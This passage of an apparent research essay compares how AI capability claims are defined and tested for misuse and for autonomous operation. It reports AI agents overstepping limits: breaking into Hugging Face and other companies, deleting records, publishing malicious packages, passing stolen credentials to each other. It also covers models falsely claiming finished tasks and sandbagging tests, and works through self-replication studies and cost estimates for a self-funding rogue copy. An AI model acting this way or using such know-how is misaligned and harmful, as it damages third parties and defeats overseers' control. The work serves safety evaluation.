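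Reliance is harder to list. If employees stop checking an agent's work because it is usually right, the agent has gained a valuable resource even though its permissions haven't changed. An outsider also can't tell from the phrase "highly relied on" how much checking Anthropic expects to remain. The company could report the share of code changes that a person reads before they take effect, and update its budget when that share falls.

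### Could a system keep its own computing power?

For a system with no authorised resources, the budget depends on how much computing power it could obtain and keep. Researchers debated this on the AI Alignment Forum, where Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that the field was neglecting the danger of systems that copy themselves and adapt. If a processor costs a dollar an hour, a system that can steadily earn that much can pay for itself and then for copies. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, but thought that a system able to hide and adapt would be almost impossible to remove, since copies could lie dormant on private computers. Segerie estimated a 60% probability that such a system would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

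One critic replied that this threat was overrated for systems of roughly human ability. Such systems would operate at the fringes of society, constantly resisting attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to match the leading developers' pace of improvement with far less computing power. The more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. Even if nobody could stop them from committing crimes, stopping them from paying for computing would be relatively easy. The critic worried more about the millions of models that people would deliberately deploy, some of them on very sensitive work.

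Others thought cutting off the supply would be hard, because processors were spread around the world and many sellers barely checked their customers' identities. One participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. A system could also hire people to buy processors in shops or set up fake AI companies. If it worked as dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different security arrangements, police might never find them all.

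The two sides were partly discussing different amounts of computing power. The participant who argued for separate groups explicitly did not claim that they could obtain 5% of the world's processors or compete with a well-funded company, and expected the groups' position to worsen over time. A system might therefore survive for years with a few hundred processors and never train a leading model. An inability claim should specify an amount of computing power, because "substantial" could mean a few hundred processors or enough to train a leading model.

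One participant in the debate also made a rough estimate for a large model of about 10 terabytes, spread over 20 machines with eight H100s each. At an assumed 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the 160 GPUs would cost 480 dollars an hour, so the 10,000 dollars in the growth example would last less than 21 hours. But the machines might produce 15,000 tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 300 agents could work at once, and each would need to earn only 1.60 dollars an hour to cover the cost.

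Segerie's dollar an hour is therefore about right for each agent, but a large model can't start with one agent and one processor. It has to get all 160 processors before it earns anything, then find paid work for hundreds of agents quickly enough to cover the rent. A smaller model might fit on a single machine and avoid this problem, though it would probably be less capable. The growth model leaves out this minimum cost, so an evaluator should check that the endowment covers the cost of running the system before assuming that it will grow.

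Anthropic's policy moved partly in the critic's direction. The first version, in 2023, set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required those safeguards. It still includes escape followed by autonomous operation among the eight routes to harm in its August 2026 report, though most of the others concern what a model could do with access inside an organisation.

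AI systems now have some of the skills that participants debated in 2024. One participant guessed that a system would need to be a decent but not amazing software engineer to support itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. In the growth model, they have improved at the work that raises *g*, while their remaining weaknesses mostly lower *s*.

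METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small deployment without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if people were determined to shut it down. These findings directly apply only inside the companies. A system elsewhere would have no free cluster, but no single owner could search every machine it might use. METR expected more robust unauthorised deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so a survival estimate based on agents from early 2026 is probably too low for the models developers have now.

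## Testing what a system can obtain for itself

Testers can't measure whether a system could obtain a resource if they supply that resource themselves. If they log an agent into a second machine and it copies itself there, they learn that it can copy itself, but not whether it could have gained access to the machine on its own.

### Decisions before the test

Testers can't let an agent defraud real people or open a bank account under a false name, so they usually simulate the people and the bank. This also keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting anyone outside the test. But the testers then have to decide how strict the simulated bank is, and the result depends heavily on that decision. A pass may mean little if the bank is lenient, while an agent that fails at a strict bank may only have needed to try a different one.

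Testers also have to choose between testing a whole scenario and testing its steps separately. Testing steps separately takes fewer resources and shows exactly where an agent fails. However, each test then starts from a position that the testers have prepared, which gives the agent everything it should have obtained in the earlier steps. For example, a test of copying begins with a working login, and a test of spending begins with a funded account.

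Some of the resources that testers provide are easy to overlook. Naming a vulnerable server helps the agent, which would otherwise have to find that server among millions. Instructing the agent to attack and switching off a safeguard also help it, and both belong on the willingness line of the resource table.

### RepliBench and later results

In 2025, Black and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, and tested five leading models on it. They identified four abilities a system would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

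Where possible, the testers simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies. The models did well when a service had a clear interface. They could rent a cloud machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But Black and colleagues report that every model failed a simple identity check, which required a photograph and a matching identity document. They expected models to do better on this check with newer image generators. Some failures came from avoidance rather than inability, as when a model claimed to have finished a task it had never started, or noticed the simulation and refused to continue.

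The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when one success in ten attempts was enough. This is a lenient standard, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a system had to complete four steps, each with a 6.7% success rate, it would finish about 0.002% of the time with one try per step. With ten tries per step, it would finish about 6% of the time, provided no failure led to its detection.

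Black and colleagues offered the benchmark as evidence for inability claims, reasoning that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself. That reasoning works only if every task is necessary for replication. A system doesn't need to pass an identity check, for example, if it can use a machine whose owner has already passed one.

These 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. This ranking may overstate their ability to acquire resources, because the simulated services were simpler than real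 ones. The institute still thought real-world success unlikely, because a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed.

### Copying onto a machine that the testers provided

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a more alarming result in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, where 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. The testers gave each system ten trials and told it to replicate, without explaining how. To succeed, a system had to log in to a second device, transfer its program and weights, install missing software and start a copy that could answer requests without the original.

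Pan and colleagues call the login step "resource acquisition", but they define self-replication as copying onto a device the system already has access to. The task did not include finding such a device, paying for it or breaking into it. The set-up also included the model's weights. The team mainly chose models that anyone can download, because an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers after copying itself.

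The study does show that copying was not much of a barrier even in early 2025. Some of the successful models were small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. In further trials, some systems copied themselves onto devices with incomplete software or too little disk space. Pan and colleagues contrast their findings with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported minimal risk from their own models. The companies had not described their scaffolding in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models.

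This study supports the claim that a model can copy itself to a machine it already controls. Its headline figure of 11 in 32 shouldn't be used to estimate how many systems could survive alone, because the testers had provided the most expensive item.

### Taking over a machine first

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, added part of the missing step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They had agents break into a server before copying a model onto it. The agents in the three replication studies started from very different positions.

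| Study | What the testers supplied | What the agent had to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Simulated services and people, and a prepared starting position for each task | One resource or step at a time |
| Pan and colleagues | A second device with access to it, the model's own weights, and the instruction to replicate | Missing software |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | A first machine, the name of a deliberately weak target with suitable processors, the model's own weights, and the instruction to attack | Control of the target |
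| Air and colleagues, closed models | The same, but with another model's weights to copy, while the developers' servers ran the agent | Control of the target |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest open-weight model in the study, produced a working copy in 19% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its rate across all runs was only 7%. The 19% figure is more useful for an autonomy claim, which usually assumes that the system will not refuse.

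Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Almost all the improvement was therefore in installing the copy, one of the steps that had been difficult for models in AISI's tests in summer 2025.

Testing the whole scenario also exposed a failure that separate tests of hacking and copying would have missed. For the open-weight models, one agent did the hacking and was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. In separate tests, the testers would have started the copying agent themselves.

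The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that it can get a weaker system running on somebody else's machine, which is an indirect capability. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can obtain its own weights, because the closed models copied Qwen's weights instead. Any copy would have Qwen's abilities, so if it attacked another server like the first, the relevant success rate would be closer to 19% than 81%.

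In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine through Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. The team had rented all four machines and directed each copy to the next target. The three processors captured in the run would take more than seven years to supply the 200,000 GPU-hours that the million-euro group could buy, and because they were on three continents, they would be a poor substitute for a training cluster.

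Air and colleagues did not test whether the system could find more machines to capture. They think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet have such processors. The test targets also lacked ordinary defences and held login details in places where real applications rarely keep them.

Nobody tried to remove the copies either. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If detection were equally likely every day and always led to removal, a captured machine would have about a 62% chance of staying captured for a week. In the growth-and-survival model, each machine would then have to capture about 0.6 others a week to keep the total steady. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to install, so finding suitable targets is likely to limit growth much more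 than installation time.

### Earning money

A system that captures a processor avoids paying rent for it, but can't use it to pay a laboratory or hire a helper. The evidence on earning money is weaker than the evidence on copying. In RepliBench, the models that persuaded simulated people to pay them could not pass the identity check, a failure that would prevent them from opening accounts at most banks. How generous a simulated person is also depends on how the testers wrote the role.

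A business simulation would test more of the necessary skills, such as setting prices and keeping customers over several weeks. But the testers would normally provide the starting cash, a sales channel and the customers, so the results would be better evidence of whether a system can manage a business than of whether it can start one. To estimate the growth rate in an autonomy budget, the testers would also have to subtract the cost of running the model.

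Testers can measure theft with simulated financial contracts, which are copies of programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. The amount an agent takes from a copy is best treated as an upper limit on what it could keep from that contract. On the real network, another thief might take the money first or an exchange might freeze it, and the agent would still need a way to spend it. If the testers use only contracts that criminals have already robbed, they also give the agent useful information by revealing that each one contains a flaw.

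A system might not need to earn anything if its customers already let it handle their money. That money would be part of the system's endowment, so a test of earning ability would miss it. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public programs that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published programs let agents carry out actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read or analyse data.

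### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

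| Resource | Supplier | Amount or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run the agents | OpenAI, for the test | Throughout the incident |
| A reason to look for weaknesses | OpenAI, for the test | 898 hacking tasks |
| Freedom from some safeguards | OpenAI, for the test | Throughout the incident |
| Internet access | OpenAI's systems, taken by the agents | From 8 July |
| Exposed credentials | Third parties, taken by the agents | 14 Hugging Face user credentials in one public dataset, and others elsewhere |
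| Storage | Another company's customer, taken by the agents | 9 to 13 July |
| Use of other organisations' systems | Third parties, taken by the agents | 41 Hugging Face production workers, among others |

The agents also obtained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the agents obtaining money, stealing model weights or keeping any computing power after the clean-up. The agents used other people's systems to store files, relay requests and reach more data, while OpenAI's servers kept running the models. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model on 25 July, and its account gives no sign of a copy running elsewhere.

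None of this shows that the agents couldn't have obtained money or weights. The answers they wanted were free to anyone with the right access, so they had little reason to try. A failed attempt would be evidence about their ability, but the report doesn't describe one.

The incident is better evidence about how quickly agents can replace a resource they have lost. In late June and early July, agents gained administrator access to a software service inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff took the service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight on 8 July. An evaluator's assumption that one clean-up would return the agents to their original endowment would have held for only about a day.

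Agents also passed resources to each other. One posted the 14 user credentials on an improvised message board, where agents in later tests could find them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model recovered a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Such a key is part of the endowment of the agent that finds it, even though the group as a whole acquired it. If agents can leave resources for one another, it makes sense to give them a single budget, since testing each agent separately would miss what they can accumulate together.

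OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents may therefore seek resources mostly when they are stuck and have plenty of time, so a short test that supplies everything they need could easily miss this behavior.

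In preliminary experiments after the incident, the missing safeguards (OpenAI's production software and instructions) reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is relevant to a claim about the released product, but it is less reassuring about a stolen copy, since a thief would probably leave the safeguards out.

The incident came several months after the assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments.

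### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from January that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

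In all four cases, the testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. These models therefore started with internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to obtain it.

| Model | What it obtained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Access to third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
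| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company's credentials and access to its production database | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | An email address, a publishing account and a security company's credentials | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered the security company's live database |
| Internal research model, one run | Access to one company's online application | Stopped after recognising that the target was real |

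The Mythos 5 run included an attempt to get money. The model needed an email address to open the publishing account, and it treated a phone number as a requirement for getting the address. It tried several ways of paying for a number and failed. It then found a free email service and no longer needed the money. It used about a quarter of its 1,881 actions to look for an email address or a phone number.

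An evaluator who had listed "money for a phone number" as a requirement would have concluded from the failure that the plan could not work. It's safer for each line in a resource table to state what the resource is for, in this case getting an email address, and to list any free way to get one. The failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to earn money, because the model tried only briefly and gave up once it had a cheaper route.

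The incidents also show that a system's survival depends heavily on what it does. The package registry removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. These intrusions were brief, though, and a company would have many more chances to notice a system that kept using its processors for months.

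Ability and willingness are hard to separate in these cases. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too confident and described the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but continued about as often. It abandoned its original route only when they told it unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. The internal research model did stop by itself, but it continued in most replays. Its single decision to stop therefore doesn't support an inability claim or give much confidence that it would stop again.

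None of the models in the first three incidents copied itself out of its test environment. As with OpenAI's agents, their task gave them no obvious reason to try. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate AISI test, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

### A system that starts with nothing

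In each of these incidents, a company paid to run the model. The Anthropic runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a failed search for a phone number cost the model nothing. A system that rented its own machines would have to pay for all of that time. At the 480 dollars an hour estimated earlier for a large model, 34 hours would cost about 16,000 dollars.

The incidents show that a model already running at someone else's expense, with an internet connection, can sometimes obtain credentials and use other people's systems. They can't show whether a system with no authorised resources could get started. They are therefore strong evidence for an autonomy budget inside a developer's company, but they are relevant to a copy on a stolen machine only if the thief keeps the machine running.

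Step-by-step tests can start an agent with no resources, but they miss how one step affects the next. An agent could pass separate tests of fraud, renting a server and staying hidden, yet fail when it has to do all three, because the fraud victim's complaint leads the police to the server before the agent has moved. Separate tests can also underestimate an agent. One that fails the renting test might never need to rent, because it could take over a server instead, as agents did in the Palisade study.

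Testers could learn more by repeating a successful whole-scenario trial and withdrawing one resource at a time. In the Palisade experiment, they could first withhold the target's name and put the agent on a closed network of several hundred machines, only a few of which have suitable processors. They could then add simulated owners who look for intruders. In another version, they could give the agent 24 hours of paid computing and check whether it was still running a month later. If the success rate falls sharply without the target's name, anyone who claims that the system could survive alone has to explain how it would find targets.

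## Whether one definition of capability can serve both threat models

One definition of capability might cover both misuse and autonomy, because tests of the two differ mainly in what the testers supply. A developer could then compare the two claims and see when evidence for one also supports the other. A shared definition is difficult, however, because a system acting alone can change its own budget.

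### A candidate definition

The following definition is a proposal, not an established standard. Model *M* can achieve result *T* from endowment *E* within time *t*, with probability at least *p*, given who chooses the actions and whether acquisition is allowed. In symbols:

Can(*M*, *T*, *E*, *t*, *p*; *c*, *a*) if and only if Pr(*T* within *t* | *M*, *E*, *c*, *a*) ≥ *p*.

Here *c* is the chooser, either a person or the system itself, and *a* is on or off. When *a* is on, the model can add to *E* during the scenario. The probability is for a chooser that is trying to achieve *T* and gets the best work out of *M* that *E* allows, so it includes gains from any better prompts, tools and fine-tuning that fit within *E*.

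| Who chooses the actions | Acquisition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Off | A criminal pays for fine-tuning, and *E* already contains everything the criminal can buy or steal |
| A person | On | In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude collected passwords with the operators' approval |
| The system | Off | A company's agent misuses only the processors it already has |
| The system | On | A stolen copy earns the money for its own machines |

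In a misuse claim, a person normally chooses the actions and the system does not obtain resources itself. In an autonomy claim, the system does both. The other two combinations cover mixed cases.

The closest precedent comes from Sharkey and colleagues. Their concept of contextual capability resembles the definition with acquisition off, and their concept of reachable capability resembles it with acquisition on. Neither concept specifies a time limit, a probability or who directs the system. Critch and Krueger also allow for change after release. If a system becomes prepotent while in use, they count that moment as the deployment of a prepotent AI.

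A claim that a model "cannot" do something dangerous needs a low *p*. A system that succeeds in 4% of attempts is unreliable, but that rate is far too high if a success causes an epidemic. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves models' reasoning, also defines capability by a success rate within a computing budget. It uses one threshold for tasks a model can solve reliably and another, close to zero, for tasks that are practically impossible for it.

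The definition also implies that if *E* includes a state's entire weapons programme, a pocket calculator "can" make a nuclear weapon, because the state will succeed with or without the calculator. A misuse claim therefore needs a second probability, for the same person with the same resources but without *M*, and the model's contribution is the difference between the two. An autonomy claim doesn't have this problem, because without *M* nobody is making the attempt.

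### Ability as success when trying

Philosophers often start from a different idea, the conditional analysis of ability, under which a person can do something if trying would lead them to succeed. Applied to language models, the analysis implies that a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. These conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software.

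Requiring an attempt excludes accidental successes. If somebody tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. A tester can check whether the model is adding by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which shouldn't. Excluding accidental successes helps testers predict how the model will handle new questions, but it matters less for harm, because a system that breaks into a hospital's computers by luck has still broken in. The resource-based definition therefore counts every success and relies on *p* to exclude flukes.

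The two approaches also differ in whether they limit the resources used to find a prompt. The conditional analysis only requires that suitable conditions exist, so a prompt that brings out an ability counts whether it takes a minute or a year to find. The resource-based definition requires the search to fit within *E* and *t*.

Fine-tuning makes this difference larger. If a fine-tuned model counts as a new model, the original in the 200,000-dollar example lacks the ability, although success after very little training would be indirect evidence that the ability was already there. But the original is the model the criminal will download, so it is the one that matters for a decision about release. Under the resource-based definition, the original counts as having any ability that *E* can give it.

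Lehrer and Chisholm's well-known objection to the conditional analysis concerns people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) offers an explanation of why the objection is so powerful. A similar problem would arise for a model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt an attack. It would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can attack if nothing can make it try.

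Specifying the resources helps with misuse claims, because somebody who holds the weights and can afford to train away the refusals can get an attack out of the model, while somebody with an ordinary account can't. An autonomy claim that specifies resources still doesn't establish whether the system would ever try.

### One training run in three settings

The 200,000-dollar training run shows how much the settings matter. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, it takes about 67,000 GPU-hours. Suppose that a successful run always leads to the harmful result, that everyone has the training data, and that the model manages the run itself, which includes preparing the data, choosing the training settings and noticing problems. Suppose also that the current model succeeds in 30% of runs and its successor will succeed in 60%. All figures in this example are invented.

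A user with 1 million dollars can pay for five runs, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the runs are independent, but it stays at 30% if one shared weakness decides the outcome of every run. The user could also hire an engineer who gets 60% of runs right. Even if the engineer's wages used up the money for one run, the chance that at least one of the other four works would be 97%, assuming those runs are independent.

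An agent inside a company is authorised to use 1,000 processors for other work. The run takes it 67 hours. If employees have a 20% chance each day of noticing and stopping the run, it has a 54% chance of finishing, and the first attempt has a 16% chance of success. If a run fails unnoticed, the agent can start another. With up to five runs, its total chance of success is about 26%.

An agent starting with nothing has to find a machine, a copy of its weights and the money. Suppose it has a 5% chance of obtaining enough for one run and keeping the machines until the run ends. Its chance of success is then 5% of 30%, or 1.5%. The successor is also better at acquiring resources, and has a 10% chance of obtaining and keeping enough for a run.

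| Setting | Current model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| User with 1 million dollars and no engineer | 83% | 99% |
| Agent with authorised use of a cluster | 26% | 41% |
| Agent starting with nothing | 1.5% | 6% |

If *p* is 10%, the current model has the capability when the user runs it and when it runs inside the company, but not when it starts with nothing. The successor is twice as good at both skills, which makes the agent that starts with nothing four times as likely to succeed. The user's chance of success rises by only 16 percentage points, because money had already made up for most of the model's mistakes.

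Testers can also use the calculation to work out what chance of acquiring the resources would bring a model to the 10% threshold from nothing. That chance is 33% for the current model but only 17% for the successor, so the same acquisition result may be reassuring for one model and not for the next.

Testers can measure an agent's skill at training models separately by supplying the computing power. Kinniment and colleagues did this in one of their hardest tasks, which was to fine-tune a small model. Success would have been strong evidence of what an agent can do once it has a cluster, but it would not have shown whether an agent starting with nothing could get one.

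### When a misuse result also covers autonomy

It would save a great deal of testing if a model that no malicious user could use to achieve *T* were also unable to achieve *T* by itself. This follows if three conditions hold:

- The user's budget, access and time cover everything the system could have at any point, including what it acquires.
- The user could direct the model to take every action that the system would take by itself.
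- The testing brings out all the model's ability.

To prove this, suppose the system could achieve *T* by itself with probability at least *p*. The user has the resources for every step and could tell the model to take each one, so the user could also achieve *T* with probability at least *p*. Testing that brought out the model's full ability would have revealed this, so the developer could not have made the misuse claim.

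The condition on resources fails easily. Suppose a developer tests for a novice with 50,000 dollars and finds that the model can't produce the harmful result. An agent with 1,000 of the company's processors would use 50,000 dollars' worth of computing in about 17 hours. A larger test budget would not necessarily fix the comparison, because a criminal with a million dollars still can't buy permission to change the code that trains the company's next model. The time available can also differ, since a criminal group might give up after four months while a copy of the model on a forgotten server could keep working for years.

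The developer has to compare the budgets one resource at a time, using the most the system could ever hold. In the earlier growth example, a system that started with 10,000 dollars, a fifth of the novice's money, and survived for a year had about 126,000 dollars, more than twice the novice's money.

An AI system might also have access that no user knows about. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability in a test from holding back effort on safety work, such as a security review. If a company's agent finds a weakness during a review and doesn't report it, it has a way into the system it reviewed that an outside user would have to discover.

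The condition on direction can fail because of the test's own rules. Suppose an attack depends on a login code that expires after 30 seconds. In the misuse test, a person approves each step, so the code always expires before the model can use it, although the model would have succeeded without supervision. Testers can avoid this by letting the person hand over control and tell the model to do whatever works.

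Handing over control doesn't help if the model refuses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked, but a user who asked a released model for the same break-in might get a refusal, and the tester would record a failure. A misuse result that depends on refusals may be valid for users with ordinary accounts, but it can't support an autonomy claim.

### A model that underperforms when tested

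Sandbagging violates the condition on testing. Suppose a model can write working malware but deliberately writes broken code for anyone who asks, including testers and criminals. If no user can overcome this within the budget, the misuse claim is true but the autonomy claim is false, because the model can still write malware for its own use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs.

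*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three had no password lock, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models.

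The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, which made their mistakes look genuine. The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got three of the five models wrong.

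Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Honest models sometimes improved too, which made them look like sandbaggers. That wouldn't matter for an inability claim, which depends on what a model can do, not on why it did badly at first.

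But evaluators of dangerous abilities may not have correct answers to train on. The blue team could take its examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, while a developer testing its own strongest model may have no stronger one to copy. For a new kind of weapon, there may be no correct answer to use. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

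Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game this worked better than reading the models' answers, but the odd habits still caused false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such detectors behave differently from model to model and detect new types of deception poorly.

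A simpler check on elicitation, from the ARC Evals protocol, is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. This should catch a careless test, but it won't catch a model that hides its ability from every team. A developer that extends a misuse result to autonomy therefore also has to explain how it ruled out sandbagging on the task in question.

### Why autonomy results don't cover misuse

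A model that can't do anything harmful by itself may still be dangerous when a skilled person uses it. Suppose a chemist with a laboratory can carry out nine of the ten steps in making a poison but has been stuck on the tenth for a year. A model that can't operate a computer and would fail every test of autonomy might explain the missing step in a paragraph, allowing the chemist to finish the poison.

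ARC Evals warned that its autonomy protocol would not catch dangers such as a model with superhuman ability in one narrow scientific field, or advice that greatly increases the number of people able to create an engineered pandemic. The protocol scores models by how long the tasks they can handle would take a human. ARC Evals thought that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but this estimate covered only risks from autonomous systems. A developer that quoted it as a general safety result would be leaving out the risk from malicious users, such as a chemist who gets help from the model.

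The chemist also supplies things the model would struggle to acquire. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but can't yet replace the biological materials and physical experiments needed to make a pathogen. The need for these is a serious obstacle for a system acting alone and a much smaller one for somebody who already has a laboratory.

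A finding that a model can't do a task with one budget also applies to any smaller budget, provided that the conditions on direction and testing hold. But a criminal may have a laboratory and no computing cluster, while a company's AI agent has only a cluster. Neither budget includes everything in the other, so the developer has to test both.

### Two definitions, or one test for everything

If the two claims need separate tests so often, perhaps they should also have separate definitions. The best reason to separate them is that they rely on different evidence. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argued that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also argued that ambitious harm was very difficult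 under its monitoring because the model had limited ability to reason covertly and to carry out complex long-term plans.

A misuse budget leaves out most of what a sabotage assessment has to measure, because the user provides the goal, can do the long-term planning, and may run the model on machines that nobody monitors. A team that assessed sabotage with a form designed for misuse might spend weeks estimating GPU-hours and never check whether the model could hide a plan. IAPS adds that, as models show more dangerous capabilities, whether they would use them matters as much as whether they can.

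However, whether a model would attempt *T* is a separate question from whether it could succeed. The model's goals help determine whether it would make the attempt, and a definition of capability can leave them out. Planning ability and monitoring affect whether an attempt succeeds, so a single definition can account for them in the probability of success.

Separate definitions also leave it unclear which one covers mixed cases. If someone steals a model, pays its running costs for a month and disappears, a team working on misuse and a team working on autonomy could each reasonably leave the case to the other.

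A developer could instead run one test at the larger budget and apply the result to both claims. This would avoid the considerable expense of a second programme. ARC Evals designed its protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. A test with a generous budget is also less likely to miss a capability. Kinniment and colleagues recommended considering the most powerful agents that might be created from a model, and the 36-dollar experiment in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* showed that a little extra computing can raise a score substantially. If a model fails with more resources than either a criminal or the system could have, and the testers have brought out all its ability, both inability claims follow.

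But one budget may not be larger than the other for every resource, since a malicious user might have a laboratory and an AI system might have a computing cluster. To cover both, the testers would have to combine the larger amount of each resource, perhaps a million dollars, 1,000 processors, a laboratory, an administrator's password and a year to work. No real actor has all of these. If the model succeeded, the developer wouldn't know whether a criminal or the company's own agent could do the same with fewer resources.

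The combined test would therefore work best as a first screen. A developer could stop testing if the model failed, and test misuse and autonomy separately if it succeeded. As models get stronger, they will probably fail such a generous test less often, so the screen will save less work.

### One definition with two settings

The best argument for a shared definition is that it makes both teams work from the same list of resources. For each resource, somebody has to decide whether it is in *E*, is something the system might acquire, or is out of reach. An evaluator can also change one setting at a time. If the thief who stole a model stops supporting it, for example, the evaluator removes the money for the monthly bills from *E*, switches acquisition on if it was off, and recalculates the probability.

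Critics could object that using the same form for both claims hides how much acquiring resources depends on ability. The evaluator assumes a criminal's resources, *E*, before the test, but for a system acting alone, *E* covers only what it starts with, and it may obtain more. A reader who sees *E* in both claims could easily mistake the system's starting money for a fixed limit.

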